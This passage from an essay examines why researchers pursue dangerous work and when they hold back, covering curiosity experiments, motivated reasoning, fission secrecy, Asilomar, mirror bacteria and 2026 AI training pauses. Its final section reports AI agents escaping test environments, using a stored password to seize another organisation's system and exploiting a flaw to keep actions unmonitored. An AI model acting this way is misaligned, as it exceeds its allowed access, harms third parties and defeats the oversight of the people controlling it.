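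In the first experiment, with 32 people, participants gambled less often when the chance of a shock was higher and more often when they wanted the prize more. In the researchers' statistical model, a one-unit rise in their rating of the prize roughly doubled the odds that they would gamble, enough to take someone from accepting half the gambles to accepting about two-thirds. Curiosity and hunger had similar effects. The pattern held in a second experiment with 29 people and in two brain-scanning experiments with 61 people in total, one of which used trivia questions instead of magic tricks.

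The second experiment tested whether curiosity makes a risk look smaller. Before each decision, participants estimated their own chance of winning. The researchers found no evidence that more curious people gave higher estimates, and their data favoured a model without any such effect by about 175 to 1. So curious participants seem to have seen the risk correctly and taken it anyway. However, they were shown the odds on a wheel. An AI researcher isn't shown the odds of a catastrophe, so she has much more room to persuade herself that the risk is small.

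Curiosity also did not stop people from considering the danger. They turned down more gambles as the risk rose, and in the first two experiments the researchers found no evidence that the effect of curiosity changed with the level of risk. In this setting, curiosity was one consideration among several, and others could outweigh it. This fits badly with a strong reading of Oppenheimer's remark, in which people don't argue about a sweet enough problem until they have solved it.

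The experiment by Lau and colleagues measured curiosity but, unlike the pen experiment, did not control it, so a trick that made someone curious may also have been more entertaining. The brain scans do not resolve this ambiguity. When people accepted a gamble, activity increased in the striatum, a region involved in reward, whether they were gambling for knowledge or for food. The researchers suggest that curiosity works like an appetite, which can draw people towards something without being unpleasant, whereas Loewenstein thought of it as a deprivation. The lottery experiments in *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* produced the result given in its title, which is closer to Loewenstein's view.

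### From a shock to oneself to a risk to others

Hsee has connected his pen experiments with dangerous research. In a comment that Chicago Booth published, he asked whether people might develop new weapons of mass destruction just to satisfy their curiosity, without paying enough attention to the risks. His experiments can't show whether people would do this.

Participants in these studies risked only small shocks, and only to themselves, to satisfy their own curiosity. Lau and colleagues set the shock at a level that each participant found uncomfortable but not painful, and never delivered one. Most participants had expected a shock, but they presumably also trusted a university not to injure them. Accepting brief discomfort to see how a trick works is hardly a mistake. Nothing in these results suggests that the participants would have risked a stranger's life for the same knowledge, which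 would be monstrous.

A student can click a pen before thinking about it, but physicists needed years to build a hydrogen bomb. If curiosity is as brief and impulsive as Loewenstein thought, they had plenty of time to recover from it. On the other hand, the experiments may make curiosity look weaker than it is in science. A question that someone has studied since adolescence and built a career on may be much harder to give up than the question of how a magic trick works.

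An experiment could come somewhat closer to research that risks a pandemic by making the participants' choices harm someone else. For example, one group might click pens that may or may not take a pound from a children's charity, while another group would know in advance which pens do. If the first group still clicked more, curiosity would have made people willing to impose a small harm on others. The harm would be far smaller than a pandemic, but it would fall on people who had not agreed to it.

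### Kunda and the need for a good case

Curiosity is enough to explain why someone wants to do an experiment, but not why they come to believe it is justified. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence on how wishes influence beliefs and distinguished the wish to reach a correct conclusion, whatever it is, from the wish to reach a particular one. The first leads people to use the methods they consider most appropriate, and the second leads them to use the methods most likely to give the answer they want.

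In her account, people who want to believe something search their memories for facts and principles that support it, and may combine these into new theories. A student who wants to do well at university might remember more of her past successes than her failures, and then work out why someone with her personality is likely to succeed. She feels that she is reviewing the evidence honestly, and does not notice that she also knows things that would support the opposite conclusion.

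But people can't believe whatever they like. Kunda argues that they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they often have to accept the unwelcome conclusion if they can't. A chemist who wants to keep working with a nerve agent can't simply decide that it is harmless, but she can more easily decide that her laboratory's safety record is excellent, especially if it is already fairly good.

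Scientists are trained to construct cases that persuade dispassionate observers, so a researcher's argument for carrying on may be careful, well informed and hard to answer even if she believes it because she wants to carry on. When dangerous research raises many uncertain questions, she also has more arguments to choose from. There are respectable arguments on both sides of whether advanced AI is near and whether slowing down would help or backfire, so someone who wants to continue rarely has to invent one.

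Critics in the 1970s argued that apparently self-serving beliefs might have nothing to do with wishes. For example, an AI researcher who had heard thirty years of broken promises about thinking machines could reasonably expect another thirty, whether or not he loved his job. Kunda replied that wishes affect belief through ordinary processes such as memory, so finding such a process does not rule out the influence of a wish. She makes a good case that this happens in general, but it remains very difficult to tell whether it happened to one person on one occasion.

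Her review also covers attempts to make people think more carefully. People who expected to have to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, and in one study they predicted other people's answers on personality tests more accurately and were less overconfident. But in experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this worked only if people were told before they saw the information that they would have to justify themselves. Telling them after they had seen it, just before they gave their judgement, made no difference. A safety review that starts after the researchers have made up their minds may come too late for the same reason.

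Trying hard to be accurate does not help people who lack a better method, and it can make their judgments worse if it leads them to pay more attention to irrelevant details. This is a particular problem for catastrophe estimates, because nobody has a well-tested way to estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone. Even a researcher who sincerely wants the right answer may not get much closer to it.

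### Bandura and the avoidance of guilt

A person can see a danger clearly and still feel innocent. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, called the ways in which people manage this *moral disengagement*. In his theory, people normally avoid doing what they think is wrong because they would condemn themselves for it afterwards. They can escape this self-condemnation without giving up their standards, by describing what they are doing in a way that makes the standards seem not to apply. Bandura listed eight such mechanisms. Six of them match things that scientists have said or could easily say:

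| Mechanism | What a person does | An example from science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a worthy purpose | Oppenheimer telling Los Alamos that it is good to find out how the world works |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act a harmless name | Los Alamos staff calling the atomic bomb "the gadget" |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares the act with something worse | AI researchers saying that their competitors are less careful |
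| Displacement of responsibility | Says that someone in authority is responsible | Bridgman placing responsibility for the bomb on the government and the people |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads responsibility among many people | An engineer saying that she is one of thousands working on a model |
| Ignoring or distorting consequences | Avoids thinking about the harm, or plays it down | A biologist saying that nobody will ever misuse his results |

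The other two mechanisms are treating the victims as less than human and blaming them for what happens to them. Both are probably more common in war than in laboratories, where the possible victims are usually strangers whom the researcher has nothing against.

Bandura's mechanisms could help explain how someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone keeps working on it. Kunda's motivated reasoner would lower the estimate, whereas a person who displaces responsibility can leave it at 10 percent and conclude that governments should address the risk.

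The table cannot show that any of these people were deceiving themselves. "The gadget" was useful for secrecy as well as for comfort. A nurse may be right to say that the doctor is responsible for a prescribed dose, and some AI companies probably are less careful than others. Calling a statement moral disengagement assumes that the speaker is doing something wrong and should feel guilty about it, which requires a separate argument.

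### Interviews with computing researchers

The most relevant evidence from working researchers concerns ordinary computer science rather than catastrophe. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computing researchers at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their work. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and the rest were professors. Nine of the 20 worked mainly on AI or related subjects.

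All 20 researchers said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively, even though 18 had already seen their own work have such consequences. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none. Most thought about them only when a grant application, an ethics form or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong.

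The interviewers identified four ways in which researchers deflected responsibility without meaning to:

- They left the problem to others. One person had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and had come to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us".
- They relied on university ethics boards. These boards protect the people who take part in a study, and US rules prevent them from considering its effects on society.
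- They trusted their own good intentions. One said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful".
- They doubted that their work would have much effect. A language researcher thought that anyone who wanted to produce fake news in bulk would probably use a different model.

These fit Bandura's list well. Researchers can shift responsibility to funders and ethics boards, use their good intentions to justify the work morally, and make the consequences look small by doubting its impact. But Do and colleagues give more weight to simpler explanations. The researchers had no established method for anticipating harm, many felt unqualified to do it, and their careers depended on publishing quickly. Students assumed that their supervisors would spot any problems, while some professors believed that ethics courses had prepared the students. If a researcher would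 gladly use a good checklist, her failure to anticipate harm may not be a way of protecting herself from guilt.

Three interviewees did end a project or drop an idea because of its unintended consequences, and one student recalled a supervisor rejecting an idea because people could misuse it. So it was possible to stop, at least when the project was small and someone senior objected early.

Widder and colleagues (2022) interviewed people whose work is much easier to misuse: contributors to open-source deepfake software, which can produce convincing fake videos of real people. According to Do and colleagues' summary of the study, the contributors felt unable to control what others did with their code, because open-source software is by principle free for anyone to use. They do lack that control once they have released the code, but they chose to release it on those terms, so their lack of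 control is partly their own doing. A developer who cites this lack of control when deciding whether to release the next version is using the result of an earlier choice to excuse a new one.

Neither study shows that curiosity caused any of this. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and the interviewers chose people whose work could lead to systems for the public. Both sets of interviews took place before most researchers had seen what ChatGPT could do. Researchers working on frontier models today have heard far more about possible harm, and some may think about it every day.

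### Why Bengio looked the other way

Yoshua Bengio is one of the few leading AI researchers to have written at length about why he once set the danger aside. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he says that he began his research in 1986 and that for most of his career it was a purely scientific attempt to understand intelligence, "a pure pursuit of knowledge, beautiful, but mostly detached from society". For most of those years he did not think about harmful uses, because the results were so far from human abilities.

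Bengio paid attention to ethics once AI became an industry. He helped produce a declaration on responsible AI in Montreal and wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons. He also read and evaluated Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI before it was published. He writes that he followed Russell's arguments intellectually but had not taken in what they meant for his own career. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to possible catastrophe.

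He had reasons for this that many of his colleagues shared. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory seemed too incompetent to be frightening. He expected society to benefit greatly long before the danger arrived, and he thought nobody could design safety measures for machines that did not exist yet. Meanwhile, he kept trying to give AI the ability to reason deliberately, which was one of the main things he thought it lacked.

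When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed. When he wrote the essay in August 2023, he was 90 percent confident that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years. He had also signed a letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Bengio thinks that people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, which leads them to dismiss the danger or take comfort in reassuring arguments. His explanation is close to Kunda's and Bandura's. He does not say that curiosity kept him from seeing the danger, though the beauty of the research presumably made it more painful to question. His memory may be unreliable, since people who change their minds can exaggerate how wrong they used to be. But he was criticising himself and admitted that he was probably still biased, which makes his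 account more credible than most.

### A test for one's own reasons

A researcher who has a reason for continuing could ask herself four questions about it:

1. **Did the reason come before or after the choice?** A dated note from before she took the job would be better evidence than her memory.
2. **Would the choice change if the reason failed?** Suppose she says that a rival is six months behind, and then learns that the rival has given up. If she has found a new reason to continue by the evening, the old one was not what kept her there.
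3. **Would she accept it from a rival?** If her reason is that her company is the careful one, she needs evidence that would persuade people at another company, or at least an outsider.
4. **Did she name a stopping condition in advance?** "I will leave if things get dangerous" is too vague. "I will leave if the company releases a model that has failed its own safety test" is something that a friend could hold her to.

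The experiments give some support for setting stopping conditions early. People clicked less when they first predicted how they would feel, and having to justify themselves improved their judgement only when they knew beforehand that they would have to. Nobody seems to have tested whether stopping conditions have the same effect on researchers.

The second question comes closest to capturing what a rationalization is, but people can easily answer it dishonestly while it is hypothetical. A stopping condition lets other people check the answer.

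Asking researchers what would make them stop is informative, but no single answer proves much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 100 researchers would stop if their stated reason failed and the other 50 would not. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second have named a stopping condition, a researcher who named one has a 75 percent chance of being in the group that would stop, compared with 33 percent for a researcher who did not. Judging the researchers by their answers alone would misclassify 30 of the 100.

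The test suits Bengio's belief that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, because that reason eventually stopped holding and he has described what he did next.

He had chosen the research and been doing it for many years before he thought he needed a reason to feel safe about it. When he read Russell's book, the reassuring answer was already common among his colleagues, so it was easy to find.

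When the reason no longer held, he publicly changed course within a few months, which is the strongest evidence that the reason had mattered to him. He first looked for signs that ChatGPT was still far from human reasoning, which was a comforting thing to do but also a sensible one.

We learn little from the question about rivals, because if human-level AI was a century away, nobody's research was an urgent threat and Bengio could accept the same argument from any laboratory. A more revealing question would have been whether he would accept it from scientists in another field, such as virologists who said the dangerous version of their experiment was still decades away.

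He does not mention a stopping condition. In 2019 he could have written down what an AI system would have to do to change his mind, such as holding a long conversation on any subject without revealing that it was a machine. He might then have recognised sooner that a system had met the condition, and would have had less reason to look for its mistakes.

The belief comforted Bengio, and he seems to have needed it to continue his research in the same way, though it was not why he started. Many researchers' reasons are probably like this, which is why asking whether someone is sincere is so often unproductive.

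### True rationalizations and convenient refusals

A reason that fails the test may still be correct, as Hinton's "normal excuse" may be. Bengio's belief would have been just as comforting if he had been right about the date, and he would have had much less to regret. A researcher whose reason fails the test should ask someone else to check it, preferably someone who would lose nothing if the reason is wrong.

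A reason can also pass the test and still be bad. A virologist who risks a pandemic out of curiosity isn't rationalizing, because curiosity is her real reason and she would stop if she were no longer curious.

People can rationalize a refusal just as easily. A biologist whose experiment has failed for two years may decide it is too dangerous when her grant runs out. An engineer may say he is resigning over safety when the main reason is that he dislikes his manager, and others may refuse because they enjoy being admired for their conscience. Each could ask whether they would return to the work if it turned out to be safe.

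Some of the physicists who stayed away from the hydrogen bomb in early 1950 may have cited moral objections because these sounded more respectable than a preference for studying mesons. Hans Bethe's stated reasons are easier to believe than most, because he had said in advance that a war might change his mind, and his opposition weakened when one came.

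## When researchers have held back

People's actions when a fascinating problem looks dangerous are better evidence about restraint than the reasons they give. Physicists tried to keep discoveries about nuclear fission secret in 1939 and 1940. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and others stopped trying to build mirror-image bacteria around 2024. In 2026 two AI companies paused some of their training. Useful points of comparison are how attractive the problem was, how many rivals there were, whether people held back before or after technical success, what they gave up, and whether the restraint lasted.

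### Szilard and the secrecy over fission

Leo Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since the early 1930s. If a nucleus split by one neutron released two or more, each of those could split another nucleus, and the energy released would grow very quickly. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and wanted the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he knew of no element that would do this until January 1939, when he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium.

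Szilard badly wanted to know whether splitting uranium released spare neutrons, but he also wanted to keep the answer from Germany. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, because he thought Joliot and Enrico Fermi were the people most likely to look for these neutrons. Fermi, at Columbia University in New York, considered a chain reaction a remote possibility and saw no need for secrecy. By Szilard's later account, Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by remote and, when Fermi said 10 percent, objected that this was not remote if they might die of it.

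On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn found the neutrons, using radium that Szilard had rented. According to OSTI's *leo szilard*, a short history from the US Department of Energy, Fermi's team in the same building and Joliot's in Paris also found them that month. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Edward Teller did not. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* so that the date would show who had been first, but asked the editor not to print them yet, to keep the findings secret.

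*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, records that leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing. Joliot refused, apparently because an American letter on the subject had already appeared. The Columbia group then gave up and published as well. On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Two days later, probably prompted by Joliot's paper, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army that nuclear explosives might be possible.

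Joliot could have kept the secret and still satisfied his curiosity, since he would have known the answer either way. Nor was curiosity at stake for Szilard, who never proposed to stop the research and was pushing it harder than anyone. Secrecy did threaten Joliot's priority, along with a tradition of open science that he valued, so the case is a better test of the wish to be first than of curiosity.

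Szilard tried again in 1940 to keep a result secret. A chain reaction in ordinary uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and measurements at Columbia that spring showed that very pure graphite would work. When Szilard suggested withholding the measurements, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, agreed with Szilard, and this time the group did not publish.

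Historians disagree about whether keeping Fermi's graphite measurement secret hindered Germany. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, almost certainly because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a single plant in Norway. Some historians conclude that the secrecy came just in time to keep Germany from using graphite, which was cheap and would have worked. But according to the historian Mark Walker, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and the army then decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. If Walker is right, the army would have learned little from Fermi's figure, though a firm number might have made the expense look more worthwhile. Germany also spent so little on its project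 that it would have been far from a bomb even with a working reactor.

In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, asked Szilard whether to publish a letter arguing that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that might also split easily. Turner held the letter back. In July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested much the same idea to the German army, having worked it out from results already published by others. Researchers can keep a difficult measurement secret for longer than an idea, because a rival needs the equipment and materials to repeat the measurement.

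Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, writes that physicists' self-censorship took over a year from the first attempt to become fairly complete. By then war had broken out, and Joliot's own group had put some of its findings in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences. More people probably stopped publishing because of the war than because of Szilard's appeals. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the Americans were no longer publishing on fission, guessed from their silence what they were hiding, and wrote to Stalin.

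### The unilateralist's curse

Szilard's first attempt failed although most of the physicists he approached agreed with him. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It can arise when any one of several people could do something that would affect everyone, and each decides independently whether to do it. Even if most of them correctly judge that it would be a mistake, whoever overestimates the benefits most will go ahead. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and, meaning no harm, mentions the discovery at a conference.

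Suppose ten independent groups could each carry out a dangerous project, and each has a 10 percent chance of going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. If curiosity raises each group's chance to 20 percent, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about 89 percent.

An increase of that size is plausible. Doubling the odds, as in the magic-trick experiment by Lau and colleagues, would raise a 10 percent chance to 18 percent, though nobody knows how much curiosity affects a laboratory's decisions.

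Requiring groups to agree before anyone starts makes a large difference:

| Rule | Project happens if each group has a 10 percent chance of wanting it | If each has a 20 percent chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One willing group is enough | 65 percent | 89 percent |
| At least two groups must want it | 26 percent | 62 percent |
| At least six groups must want it | 0.01 percent | 0.6 percent |

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend something close to the last rule. They argue that people in this position should defer to the group to some extent, even if they privately disagree. A majority rule works in the table because the groups make their mistakes independently, but scientists who choose a field because they love its problems may all make the same mistake. If each group had a 60 percent chance of wanting to go ahead, a majority would favor it 63 percent of the time, so voting would hardly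 help.

Research groups seldom decide independently. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of going ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. If they read the same papers and always reach the same conclusion, it is 10 percent. Groups can also influence each other after the first decision. Once Joliot had refused to withhold his results, the Columbia physicists had much less reason to withhold theirs, so one refusal led to several publications.

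A veto has the opposite fault. If ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, and any one of them can stop it, the project has a 65 percent chance of being blocked. People who want to stop research should therefore also be wary of acting on a judgement that most informed people don't share.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA that included bacterial genes. Berg had planned to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he put the experiment off after Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned in 1971 to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

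Others soon found easier ways to move genes between species. In an experiment published in 1974, John Morrow and his colleagues put toad DNA into *E. coli*, which copied it as the bacteria multiplied. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), this work made entrepreneurs more interested in the method and scientists more worried that genes for cancer or drug resistance might cross between species and escape the laboratory.

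In April 1974 Berg brought together seven scientists, including James Watson and David Baltimore, at MIT. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they published an open letter in July calling for a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed".

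That is a strong claim, since nobody was inspecting laboratories. But the field was small, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results. The moratorium was also narrow. The signatories asked colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment: adding genes for toxins or drug resistance to bacteria that lacked them, and joining animal-virus DNA to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Biologists could still do many other experiments with the new methods.

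Many laboratories could have gone ahead, so on numbers alone the unilateralist's curse should have been severe. It probably helped that the moratorium was supposed to be temporary. A biologist who waited expected to return to the problem in a few months, and she would not fall behind her rivals if they waited too. Szilard, by contrast, had asked physicists to keep quiet indefinitely, when nobody could tell whether German laboratories were waiting.

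About 150 scientists, joined by lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger, but that some experiments should still be put off. Laboratories would use barriers such as sealed cabinets and, for riskier work, bacteria too weak to survive outside. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

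The pause lasted about seven months, but Berg and his colleagues had drawn attention to their work, and the resulting problems continued for years. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) lists threats of regulation, public outcry and political grandstanding, and says Berg did not want to answer when asked if he regretted speaking out. Watson came to regret signing the letter. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT. Two years later a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert took its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory that had the strict containment the rules required. The team worked there for about a month, then found that contamination had left it with the rat gene instead of the human one.

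Restraint on a few experiments did not stop the race to use the technique, and others found ways around its burdens without breaking any promise. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. Genentech, founded in 1976, built its insulin gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells, which largely avoided the rules that had sent Gilbert's team to Britain.

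The pause shows that rival scientists can stop together for several months. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop permanently. It is also much weaker evidence that stopping prevented a disaster, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than many had feared.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules, like hands, come in left and right versions that mirror each other. Life on Earth uses almost only left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars to build DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have every such molecule reversed.

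Mirror bacteria are appealing partly because they might be an efficient way to produce drugs made from mirror-image molecules. These drugs might last longer because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking such molecules down. Building a mirror cell would also test how well people understand life. In 2019, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and three other researchers won a $4 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to try to build one (Bhat, 2025, *The Who, What, When, Why, Where, and How of Mirror Life*). Adamala stopped after months of conversations with other scientists convinced her of the danger.

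The features that make mirror molecules useful also make mirror bacteria dangerous. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules and might not detect a mirror bacterium until it had multiplied. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. If it found enough food it could use, it might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. Each of these steps is uncertain, but the harm might be impossible to reverse.

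In December 2024, 38 authors, including some who had worked towards mirror life, published a warning in *Science* titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules for medicine. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Make Mirror Life* credits Adamala with coordinating the group.

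Unlike Szilard or Berg, these biologists held back well before anyone had the technique. According to *mirror cell life dangers* (2025), a reposted CNN article from October 2025, scientists could not yet build even an ordinary living cell from scratch. The scientists who issued the warning thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. A researcher who stopped in 2024 was therefore giving up a long and uncertain project that no rival was about to finish.

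Adamala also still had ordinary synthetic cells to study, which raise many of the same questions about how life works. She lost a field she had helped to start, but her colleagues could see that speaking out had not ended her career. Speaking out would be much harder for someone whose only expertise was in mirror cells.

Working on the safe problem may still bring researchers closer to the dangerous one. A team that learns to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts will have learned much of what it needs to assemble a mirror one. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in cells, would be useful for making drugs, but it is also one of the main missing parts of a mirror bacterium. By 2022 a Chinese group had made the ribosome's RNA components in mirror form. Scientists who agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium still disagree about which of these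 steps to allow.

By late 2026, the warning against building mirror cells was about two years old, but it hadn't really been tested because nobody could yet build one. The test will come if researchers succeed in making ordinary synthetic cells and a mirror version looks like a few years' work with a prize at the end. The problem was only fascinating in 2024, but it would then be technically sweet in Oppenheimer's full sense.

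### The 2026 training pauses

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were company decisions, so they are weak evidence of how individual researchers handle curiosity. Most of the pauses also came after something had gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and preliminary evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical under its own rules. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources to safety.

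Anthropic announced a similar pause at the end of August, after its own agents took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety measures (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

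Anthropic gave more detail as it prepared to go public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model kept trying to complete an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain control of another organisation's system.

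In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. OpenAI did not announce it until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could easily have believed training was still on hold.

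Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Dario Amodei said the company would put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, this is the only 2026 pause that a company chose without an immediate emergency, though that summer's incidents had presumably made the danger easier to imagine.

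The delay is only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more employees. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Its share-sale filing had already described a delay of more than a month, which may be the same one, and said the delay was meant to protect the model and other intellectual property from theft. A company that didn't worry about catastrophe would also want that protection.

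Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. If it trained such a model every four months, the wait would cover about 12 percent of that time. The actual delay would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei describes the wait as an initial measure, and it would have to be much longer to slow progress significantly.

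OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. Both companies have good reason to exaggerate these losses, because doing so supports their request for rules that would bind everyone. But competing companies do lose something when they pause, even for 11 days. Anthropic could afford to pause better than most, since it had raised $81.3 billion from its share sale 11 days before Amodei announced the delay.

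Neither company has given up developing more capable AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it down. By early December, OpenAI was training its best models again, and Anthropic was due to start pre-training its next one in January. Each company was still making these decisions without the coordination that *Pacing the Frontier* had asked for.

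### Timing, substitutes and outside checks

| | Fission results | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria | AI training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attraction | Very strong, with a possible bomb and a new source of energy | Very strong, with a new method for much of biology | Strong, but success was far away | Strong, with large profits as well |
| Rivals | Several laboratories in at least three countries | Many laboratories | Few, and none close | A few companies |
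| When they held back | After finding the neutrons | After the method worked, but before the most feared experiments | Before anyone could do it | After training very capable models, mostly after incidents |
| Cost | Delayed publication and some risk to priority | Months of delay, then years of rules and controversy | A line of research | Lost time against competitors |
| How long it lasted | Weeks in 1939, then for the rest of the war | About seven months | About two years so far | Days to weeks, with one delay still in force |

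Restraint seems easier early in a project, when researchers have less to give up. The mirror-life researchers had no working organism to abandon, while OpenAI had expensive models and staff waiting to continue training. But the evidence of danger is usually weakest at the start, so other people are harder to persuade. Adamala's group also had few rivals and plenty of time, so stopping early may not be the main reason it succeeded. Early opposition to the hydrogen bomb failed when Truman overruled the General Advisory Committee within about three months of its 1949 recommendation against developing the weapon.

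In all four cases, the people who held back still had interesting work to do. Szilard and Fermi went on with the fission research, biologists had other genes to study, Adamala had ordinary cells, and Anthropic moved engineers to security. So these cases don't show what researchers do when restraint leaves them without an interesting problem. A funder who wants scientists to stop a dangerous project could offer them money for a related safe one, as long as the safe project doesn't produce what the dangerous one still lacks.

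Deciding together helped the biologists in 1974, because those who waited could expect their rivals to wait too. Szilard had most of the agreement he needed but could not bring in Joliot or make up for his refusal. AI companies have the advantage of being few. If three groups each have a 10 percent chance of going ahead, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will, compared with 65 percent for ten groups. But this advantage disappears if each company expects the others to continue.

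Berg's colleagues at Asilomar were judging their own research when they agreed to resume it, though in front of lawyers and the press. OpenAI also decided for itself that its September fixes were good enough. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

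Both companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a sympathetic but sceptical commentary, thezvi says that the companies are doing good things but have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who see only part of the system can still find problems, as METR and Redwood did. But they can't assure the public that the company has fixed everything, and a company that restarts whenever it likes can do so without that assurance.

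### Why the cases give no success rate

Counting these cases would not give a reliable estimate of how often restraint works, because people remember them for being striking. Suppose researchers in some field had tried to hold back 100 times and succeeded in 10 of them. If historians remembered 8 of the successes and 9 of the 90 failures, restraint would appear to have worked in 8 of 17 cases, or 47 percent, when the true rate was 10 percent. The record could also understate how often researchers hold back, because a biologist who thinks of a dangerous experiment and holds back completely, telling nobody, will never appear in a history of science.

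Cases of restraint, and their successes, are hard to count. The recombinant DNA pause succeeded as a wait for a conference. It would count as a failure only if it had been meant to keep people from moving genes between species, which was never its purpose. The fission case looks like a failure in April 1939 but a success by the end of 1940. The 2026 pauses could count as one case or as four. The cases also influenced each other, since Asilomar gave later biologists a model to follow.

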